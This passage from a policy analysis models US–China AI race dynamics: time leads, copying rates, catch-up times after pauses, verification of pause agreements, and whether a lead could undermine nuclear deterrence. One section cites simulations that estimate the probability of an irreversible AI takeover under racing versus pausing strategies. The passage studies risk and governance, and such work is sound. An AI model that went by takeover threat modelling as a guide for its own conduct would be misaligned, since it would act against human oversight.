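where *I* is the cost of the attack and *D* is the damage from retaliation. If *I* is negligible and π is 60 per cent, victory must be worth two-thirds as much as avoiding a nuclear retaliation. At 95 per cent it need be worth only about a twentieth. The same paper contrasts this with a race to artificial general intelligence, in which it takes for granted that the winner dominates completely and the loser cannot retaliate. But a loser that still has its submarines can retaliate, so the contrast holds only if AI has already defeated the deterrent.

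The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would be decisive against a well-prepared nuclear power. According to the editors' introduction to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he does not expect the leader to gain either a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against such a state. He argues that a disarming strike is too complex to get right without real tests, and that the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its computers from outside networks. In his view, even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade such a rival.

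Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the opposite case. He argues that nuclear forces have been safe because countering them is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country. That country could then afford radar satellites that spot the wakes of submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would need smaller warheads, which he thinks could cut deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken the reluctance that restrained American leaders in the 1940s.

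His figures don't quite support a reversal, because a tenfold cut in the price of interceptors would only make them as expensive as missiles. In his example, they become cheaper because their price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. At the two launch companies whose accounts he uses, research, sales and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they were, and the cost of making and launching the rockets would still have to fall by at least two-thirds. He expects some of that fall, since components are expensive mostly because of the engineering and testing behind them.

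The cost advantage may also be brief. A follower six months behind can make its own missiles cheaper six months later, while satellite networks and orbital defences take years to build, and rivals can see them being built. His argument is therefore much more convincing for a lead of several years than for one of several months.

A short lead is more dangerous when using it requires no construction. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. AI might suddenly use them to locate another country's mobile missile launchers, and that country might not know it had happened. In the inequality, *C* would be short and *r* long. Rodriguez's guests therefore compare the speed at which AI becomes a military advantage with the speed at which threatened states adapt, and accept that a fast takeoff could open periods of vulnerability.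 They still expect slow institutions to hinder an attacker, which would have to test its system, change its military doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps without provoking a preemptive attack. The defender could also protect its launchers cheaply with decoys and netting over roads.

A false belief that a lead is decisive could be dangerous too. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the mere impression that a rival can find nuclear weapons might be enough to undermine deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. A leader that looks close to such an advantage may therefore be attacked even if its AI could never have provided one.

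### A six-month lead and a twelve-month conversion

Suppose research runs at ten times its normal speed and the leader is six months ahead, which equals five years of ordinary progress. In month 0 the leader's AI designs a new weapon, which takes 12 months to build and field. In month 6 the follower's AI can design the same weapon or a defence against it. If the follower can field either one immediately, it will have done so six months before the leader's weapon is fielded.

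| Conversion time *C* | Response time *r* | Leader ready | Follower's answer ready | Months of sole use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | Month 12 | Month 6 | None |
| 12 | 6 | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| 12 | 12 | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | Month 1 | Month 6 | 5 |
| 36 | 24 | Month 36 | Month 30 | None |

The leader keeps improving its designs, but each new one also takes 12 months to field. When the weapon enters service, it is ten ordinary years behind the leader's latest design and five behind the follower's. If the follower also needs 12 months to build weapons, the two sides' forces stay five ordinary years apart, provided that research has run at this speed for at least a year and a half. That is well short of the 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War. At ten times normal speed, a 30-year gap would require a three-year lead. At a hundred times, a six-month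 lead would equal 50 years, which is large enough by that standard, but the follower would still have the same AI in month 6.

Whether a lead is decisive also depends heavily on preparations unrelated to AI research. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should build the ability to counter fast-changing AI weapons, whatever course the race takes. A follower could do the same. If it cut its response time from 12 months to three, its response would be ready in month 9, and the leader would lose its six months of sole use even though the follower was still six months behind.

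## What happens to a lead when the leader slows or stops

If the United States stopped improving its AI today, the usual estimate is that China, about six months behind, would need about a year to catch up. On that estimate, the United States could pause for safety work for at most a year without losing first place. The estimate is partly a guess, and China would catch up sooner if it did more of its own research.

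### Why a stopped leader stays ahead longer than its lead

Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead and gains 10 points a month, so its time lead is six months. The follower also gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from copying. In the copying equation, the monthly gain from copying is a fixed share of the gap, here 8/60, or 13.3 per cent.

Now the leader stops. The follower draws level after just over 12 months, rather than the six it would take at its old speed, because it gains less from copying as the gap shrinks. Copying brings in 8 points a month when the gap is 60 points, but 4 when the gap is 30. After six months the follower is still 19 points behind and gains only 4.5 points a month.

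Gan derives a general formula. Let *a* be the speed of the follower's own research, *G* the gap when the leader stops and δ the copying rate. The gap then shrinks by *a* + δ × gap each month, and it reaches zero after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*

Here *u* compares copying with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops, so it is 8/2 = 4 in the example. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, the leader was *G*/(*a* + δ*G*) months ahead. Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives

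catch-up time ÷ time lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

| Share of follower's progress from copying | *u* | Ratio | Catch-up time with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 6 months |
| 50% | 1 | 1.4 | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 3.9 | 2 | 12 months |
| 94% | 15.8 | 3 | 18 months |

A leader can also gain extra months by slowing the follower down. When the catch-up time is 12 months and the lead is six, cutting either the copying rate or the follower's own research by 10 per cent adds about 0.6 months. In Gan's full model, halving the copying rate lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

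### Where the six and twelve months come from

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The reason it gives is that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It doesn't show a calculation for the one-year estimate.

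Gan fitted the copying rate to both figures, so citing the model as evidence for the one-year figure would be circular. The six-month lead has better support because it is close to the lead in Epoch AI's scores.

An analyst can avoid the circularity by starting from compute. If quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute does its own research at 0.45 times the leader's pace. If its lag is steady, copying must supply the rest of its progress, so *u* is 0.55/0.45, or 1.2, and a six-month lead lasts just under nine months. With a sixteenth of the compute, *u* is 3 and the lead lasts 11 months. The estimates of China's compute cited earlier range from a fifth to a sixteenth of America's, so nine to eleven months is a reasonable range on this method.

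ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers so closely. This suggests that following closely roughly halves the gap. The 13 to 14 months isn't an estimate of how long China would take to catch up if the US stopped, because China could still learn from existing American models.

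### Slowing down without stopping

A follower can catch up with the leader by copying but can't get ahead that way, so it never passes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research.

However, a leader can stay in front while its lead shrinks. The table shows what happens, with the same follower as before, if the leader slows from 10 points a month to a lower steady speed. Once the gap has settled, the leader could halt for the time shown in the last column before the follower catches up.

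| Leader's speed, points a month | Where the gap settles | Halt still available |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 points | 12.1 months |
| 5 | 22.5 points | 6.9 months |
| 3 | 7.5 points | 3 months |
| 2 | 0 | None |
| 1 | Follower passes after 16.5 months | None |

A leader that halves its speed stays ahead indefinitely, but the longest full stop it could later make without being overtaken becomes more than 40 per cent shorter.

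At full speed, the leader in Gan's model uses half its compute for research, but it needs to use only 0.86 per cent to avoid being overtaken. If it uses 0.5 per cent, the follower passes it after about 20 months. The minimum is this low because the follower does very little research. If the two sides differ only in compute, the leader needs at least as much research compute as the follower uses. For example, if the follower had a fifth of the leader's compute and used half of it for research, the leader would need to use at least 10 per cent of its own.

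One option that AI Futures Project proposes would require American companies to use 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for improving their models. That is below the 10 per cent minimum needed to keep China from passing them. However, AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. On that assumption the companies would be exactly at the minimum, so China would not pass them, but their lead would gradually disappear.

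A leader that falls behind for a time may still finish first. Gan considers a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps working. The follower overtakes it after 12 months, but then slows because it has nobody to copy and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed at the same capability. When the leader restarts, it has 64 times as much compute as it had at the beginning, and it reaches the end of the takeoff in month 39.6, before the follower. The leader would still have spent about two years in second place, which may be long enough for the follower to use its temporary lead to develop weapons.

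### A shared pause in which compute keeps growing

If both countries agree to stop advancing their AI and do so, the capability gap stays the same. But if both keep building data centres during the pause, a follower that later breaks the agreement will catch up faster than it could have at the start.

In the 60-point example, suppose the pace of the follower's own research doubles every year, as in Gan's model. The follower's own research adds 2 points a month if it breaks the agreement at the start, 4 if it waits one year, and 8 if it waits two. Copying starts at 8 points a month in every case, because the gap is still 60. So *u* falls from 4 to 2 to 1, and the formula gives catch-up times of 12.1, 8.2 and 5.2 months. Gan's full model, which also counts growth during the catch-up, gives 12, 8.6 and 5.7.

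The next table gives the catch-up time in months for other followers that start six months behind, again from Gan's model.

| Follower | Start of pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of progress from copying | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 41% from copying | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| No copying, half the leader's compute | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No copying, same compute as the leader | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

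Followers that do more of their own research catch up sooner, and their catch-up times shrink by a larger proportion during the pause. Two equally capable developers have no margin for cheating, because any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic were level on Epoch AI's scores in June 2026, so neither could have paused alone without falling behind the other.

The longer a pause lasts, therefore, the less time inspectors have to find a breach before the follower passes the leader. If they need ten months, they can catch a follower that cheats from the start in time, but one that begins cheating after a year will pass the leader before they find the breach.

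Gan uses a simple game to work out how long such an agreement could last. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time. If the other does find out in time, it restarts too, and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have about a 32 per cent chance of finding it in time, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep that chance at 32 per cent. In the example, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so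 the dates aren't forecasts.

Compute growth during a pause also makes the takeoff faster afterwards. After a 12-month pause, the leader in Gan's model would complete its takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18, and after a 36-month pause, in less than four. AI Futures Project worries that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years, therefore includes a plan for destroying compute, modelled on nuclear deterrence.

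### What the extra months buy

How much a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on what the leader does during it. For illustration, AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Gan builds these numbers into a simulation with two countries and finds an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both race. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the chance falls to 29 per cent. If it uses the compute to serve customers instead, the chance falls only to 71 per cent.

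The 29 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the danger from the follower's AI ends when the leader finishes its takeoff, perhaps because the leader's AI can defend against it. Without this assumption, the follower completes its own takeoff with less safety research, and the chance of catastrophe is 94 per cent, compared with 99 per cent in a race. The assumption therefore affects the result more than the pause does.

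Researchers also disagree about when to slow down. AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late in the takeoff, when the risks are greatest and AI can do more of the safety research itself. It prefers a rule that limits the risk each company may run, for example to about 1 per cent a month. In Gan's simulation, a monthly limit on risk reduces the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because the leader slows down late and the follower catches up when both have very capable AI. Holding research to 5 per cent of compute and safety to 25 per cent throughout, which puts more of the delay early, results in a 41 per cent chance of catastrophe. But the simulation assumes that a month of safety research is as productive at the start of the takeoff as at the end. This leaves out the main benefit that AI Futures Project expects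 from slowing down late, so the simulation can't settle the question.

### The objection that a rival would pass

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, he isn't asking them to stop training models, and he accepts that the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

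This objection is strongest if China would keep its present speed after American companies slowed down, but China would slow down too if half or more of its progress comes from copying. ChinaTalk expects that American companies would lose part of their lead, but probably not all of it, if their compute or methods were limited. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gave up a large share of its compute would lose less ground than one might expect. If companies kept developing models and only delayed releasing them, China would have less to learn from, and the lead might even grow.

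The objection is right that the time is limited. The AI Futures Project itself thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone, while an international agreement could gain years or decades. But Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Lawfare in August that serious American rules would make a deal with China more likely, and that he somewhat regretted leaving them out of Plan A. Amodei also wants Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, which would lengthen the American lead but could make a deal harder to reach. China's government called his plan a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

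AI Futures Project says the United States could address the risk of waiting too long by speeding up again if China were about to take the lead. That requires knowing how close China is. The American lead measured by Epoch AI's scores fell from 7.1 months to 4.4 when Kimi K3 came out, so a government that planned to restart with two months to spare could find that it had none.

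## A full estimate, worked through

Suppose the leader's capability in month *t* is 24/(24 − *t*), on a scale where its level today is 1. This is the hyperbolic curve from the comparison of growth laws, which becomes vertical in month 24. The leader's capability grows by about 4 per cent a month now and by about 17 per cent a month in month 18, when it reaches 4. A follower six months behind is today where the leader was six months ago, at 24/30 = 0.8.

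The task is to find the time lead in month 18 and the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. Both depend on the follower's level, *B*. The leader was at *B* in month 24 − 24/*B*, so

time lead = 24/*B* − (24 − *t*)

ratio = 1 + time lead/(24 − *t*)

In month 18 the term 24 − *t* is 6, so each month of lead adds a sixth to the ratio.

### Four cases at month 18

In case 1, the follower has equal research speed and copies nothing, so it repeats the leader's path six months late. In month 18 it reaches the leader's month-12 level, 24/12 = 2. The leader is then at 4, so the ratio is 4/2 = 2.

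In case 2 the follower works at half the leader's speed (κ = 0.5), so the lead grows by half a month each month. After 18 months the lead is 6 + 9 = 15 months. The follower is then at the level the leader reached in month 3, which is 24/21 = 1.14, and the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's is 3.5.

In case 3 the follower also works at half speed, but it copies as well, closing 10 per cent of the capability gap each month (δ = 0.1). No simple formula gives its level, so the calculation has to go month by month. On this curve the time lead changes each month by

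1 − κ − δ × time lead × ratio

The term 1 − κ is the half month that the follower loses through slower research. The rest is what it wins back by copying. Today the gap is 0.2, so copying adds 0.02 to the follower's level in the first month. A developer on the leader's curve moves at its level squared divided by 24, so the leader was gaining 0.027 a month when it was at 0.8. It needed three-quarters of a month to cover the same 0.02. The formula gives the same answer, 0.1 × 6 × 1.25 = 0.75. The lead therefore shrinks by a quarter of a month, to 5.75 months, and the next step starts from there. These are some of the 18 steps:

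| Month | Time lead | Ratio | Lost by slower research | Won back by copying | Lead a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.75 |
| 1 | 5.75 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 5.53 |
| 6 | 4.88 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 4.76 |
| 12 | 4.29 | 1.36 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 4.21 |
| 17 | 3.86 | 1.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3.76 |

The lead in month 18 is about 3.8 months, and the ratio is 1 + 3.76/6, or 1.6. Calculating in daily steps gives the same result to one decimal place.

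Case 4 starts from case 2. In month 18, when the follower is 15 months behind, it steals a model that the leader finished two months earlier and can use it at once. This raises the follower to the leader's month-16 level, which is 24/8 = 3. The lead falls to two months and the ratio to 4/3, or about 1.3.

The last column gives the time from month 18 until the follower reaches 4, the level the leader has just reached. It assumes that the leader keeps going and that the thief in case 4 returns to half speed without copying.

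| Case | Follower's level | Time lead, months | Ratio | Months until the follower reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Equal speed | 2.00 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 2. Half speed | 1.14 | 15 | 3.5 | 30 |
| 3. Half speed and copying | 2.46 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 4. Half speed, then theft | 3.00 | 2 | 1.3 | 4 |

### Are these leads decisive?

Suppose the leader's goal requires AI three times as capable as the follower's and 12 months of conversion, and the follower needs three months to field an answer once it reaches the leader's level. The leader can then succeed only if the capability ratio is at least 3 and the follower takes more than nine months to reach that level, 4, because that delay plus the follower's three months must exceed the 12 months of conversion.

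Only case 2 passes. Its ratio is 3.5, and the follower's answer arrives 33 months after month 18, which leaves the leader 21 months as the only one with the weapon. Case 1 fails both tests. Its ratio is 2, and the follower's answer is ready after nine months, three months before the leader's weapon. Cases 3 and 4 fail by more. Using the month-18 lead for the time test in case 2 would have been wrong, because a follower at half speed keeps falling behind and reaches 4 after 30 months, not 15.

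Whether a lead passes the size test depends heavily on the date. The ratio reaches 3 just before month 17 in case 2, in month 21 in case 1 and halfway through month 22 in case 3. On a curve that becomes vertical, almost any lead can produce almost any ratio if the leader gets far enough up the curve. The time test is harder to pass by waiting. In case 1 the leader is at level 8 in month 21, and the follower gets there six months later, as with every other level.

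The result would change if the goal were less demanding. For a cyberattack that needed only a 1.5-fold advantage and one month of preparation, the lead would be sufficient in cases 1, 2 and 3, but not in case 4, because of the theft.

### Which parameters decide the result

Case 3 is the best starting point for varying the parameters, because it includes both copying and slower research. The next table shows the results of halving and then doubling one parameter at a time. Takeoff length is the time the leader takes to go from 1 to 4, and each result is for the month when the leader reaches 4.

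| Parameter | Value in case 3 | Lead and ratio if halved | Lead and ratio if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead today | 6 months | 3.6 months, 1.6 | 3.9 months, 1.7 |
| Relative research speed κ | 0.5 | 5.0 months, 1.8 | 0.7 months, 1.1 |
| Copying rate δ | 10% a month | 6.3 months, 2.1 | 2.0 months, 1.3 |
| Length of the takeoff | 18 months | 3.5 months, 2.2 | 4.1 months, 1.3 |

If the follower can copy the leader and has enough time to do so, the size of the lead today hardly matters. A follower that starts three months behind and one that starts 12 months behind end up only 0.3 months apart, because copying is fastest when the gap is widest. Without copying, as in cases 1 and 2, every month of today's lead remains in month 18.

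The copying rate and the follower's research speed matter most for the lead in months, and the length of the takeoff matters most for the ratio. None of the eight changes raises the ratio to 3, the threshold for a decisive lead. Halving κ and δ together gives a lead of 8.1 months and a ratio of 2.4. Even a follower that does no research and only copies 10 per cent of the gap a month is 6.1 months behind, with a ratio of 2.0. In case 2, copying about 1 per cent a month is enough to lower the ratio from 3.5 to 3. A decisive lead in this example therefore requires a leader that stops nearly all copying, or a much faster takeoff.

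It makes little difference at ratios this small whether the follower copies a share of the raw gap or of the gap in logarithms. The logarithmic rule gives 4.4 months and 1.7.

The one flaw in case 3 as a forecast is that its lead starts shrinking at once, whereas the measured lag between Chinese and American models has been roughly steady. For a six-month lead to hold steady today, the follower must gain from copying exactly what it loses through slower research. At κ = 0.5 that takes a copying rate of 0.5/(6 × 1.25), or 6.7 per cent a month, and the lead in month 18 is then 5.2 months with a ratio of 1.9. At κ = 0 the copying rate must be 13.3 per cent, which gives a lead of 4.9 months and a ratio of 1.8. At κ = 1 the rate is zero, which is case 1, with a lead of 6 months and a ratio of 2. Gan's fitted values, a research speed of 0.13 and a copying rate of 10.6 per cent, give a lead of 5.3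 months and a ratio of 1.9 on this curve.

So an analyst who believes the steady six-month lag can forecast the lag at month 18 without knowing κ and δ separately, because it falls between 4.9 and 6 months for any mix of the two. The mix matters when somebody changes one of them, for example by cutting off distillation or chips.

How far the parameters are varied matters as much as which ones are varied. For four sample paths, Sytsma moved the key parameters up and down by 20 per cent, and each path kept the same type of outcome in at least 80 of 81 runs. This shows that small changes in the parameters rarely change the type of outcome on these paths. But 20 per cent is much less than the uncertainty about any of these parameters. For copying, doubling and halving would be closer to the actual uncertainty.

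### A checklist for someone else's estimate

1. Which measure of the lead is it? The mistake shows when someone uses one number for two purposes, for example by calling a rival six months behind and concluding that a six-month pause uses up the whole lead. In case 3 the leader is 3.8 months ahead in month 18. If it stopped then, the follower would need 5.2 months to draw level. An analyst can check a time lead on an index that covers both models, but not a catch-up time, so ask which copying rate and research speed went into it.

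2. Does the speed-up belong to the leader or to everyone? Suppose that both developers in the example grew by the same percentage on each date, because the cause was cheaper chips or published methods. The follower would be at 3.2 in month 18, only 1.5 months behind, and the ratio would still be 1.25. With a private speed-up and equal research speed, the lead is six months and the ratio is 2. An estimate is wrong if the lead in months and the ratio both hold steady while growth accelerates, because at most one of them can.

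Evidence on whether a follower speeds up on the same date as the leader, or only when it reaches the same capability, would settle the question. A rising industry-wide trend can't show this, because it also reflects the growing supply of AI chips. Burtsev thinks a better signal is whether each gain in AI's research ability is getting more effective at producing the next. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish, among other things, the share of technical advances that AI produced.

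3. What copying does it assume? One sign of an error is a follower with far less compute that nevertheless keeps a constant distance, with no copying in the calculation to explain it. Another is a copying rate that the analyst fitted to a lag and then offers as independent evidence for the same lag. A third is a catch-up figure taken from a leaderboard. The 4.8 points of extra improvement per 10 points of deficit in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* are per release. The developers in that study replaced their top models roughly every three and a half months, so the figure would translate to a copying rate of about 17 per cent a month. That would be too high, since much of the extra improvement came from developers recovering from their own weak models.

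The best observation would be a sudden cut in access to a leader's outputs, but an analyst would have to average over several releases before drawing a conclusion from it. If copying in the example fell from 10 to 5 per cent a month today, the lead after a year would be 6.7 months instead of 4.3. That 2.4-month difference is smaller than the 2.7 months by which a single release, Kimi K3, moved China's measured lag in July 2026.

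4. Which input is scarce? Be suspicious of an estimate that gives the number of AI researchers the leader could run but no figure for the chips available for experiments. It probably treats research speed as proportional to labour. In the worked example the scarce input enters through κ, and doubling κ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the lead from 3.8 months to 0.7.

Developers' budgets would help to settle this. If a developer spends a growing share of its budget on experiments as AI labour gets cheaper, that shows labour can't easily replace them. A growing share spent on running AI researchers would show the opposite. Budgets also help to measure how fast research effort grows, which Cunningham and colleagues calculate by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. If a third of the money goes to staff, which grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest to compute, which grows 3.3-fold, effort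 grows about threefold a year. Those figures are close to estimates cited in the paper, but they leave out the cost of running AI for research.

5. What counts as decisive? An estimate that calls a lead "decisive" without naming a goal, a ratio and a conversion time can't be checked. Nor can one that gives a ratio without a date, because the ratio in case 1 is 2 in month 18 and 7 in month 23.

The definition of a decisive lead can determine the whole result. Gan considers a pause agreement between two countries with equal capability and compute, in which a secret breakout succeeds once it has opened a decisive lead. If six months of full-speed progress is enough for a decisive lead, the agreement can't work at all. If it takes 12 months, the agreement can last about a year, and if it takes 18, nearly two years. In other models the threshold hardly matters. Sytsma sets it at a hundredfold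 income gap, where a leader that invested a tenth of its income in hardware would spend as much each year as the follower produces in ten years. Lowering the threshold to 50-fold raised the share of runs that crossed it by only about one percentage point, because a gap that reaches 50-fold in that model usually keeps growing.

The conversion time is easier to estimate than the required ratio, at least for weapons and factories. An analyst can look up how long comparable projects have taken and consider which stages AI would shorten. Exercises can measure the follower's response time, such as how long a utility or an air force takes to repair a newly discovered flaw. Nobody can measure the required ratio in advance, so an analyst should give results for several possible ratios.
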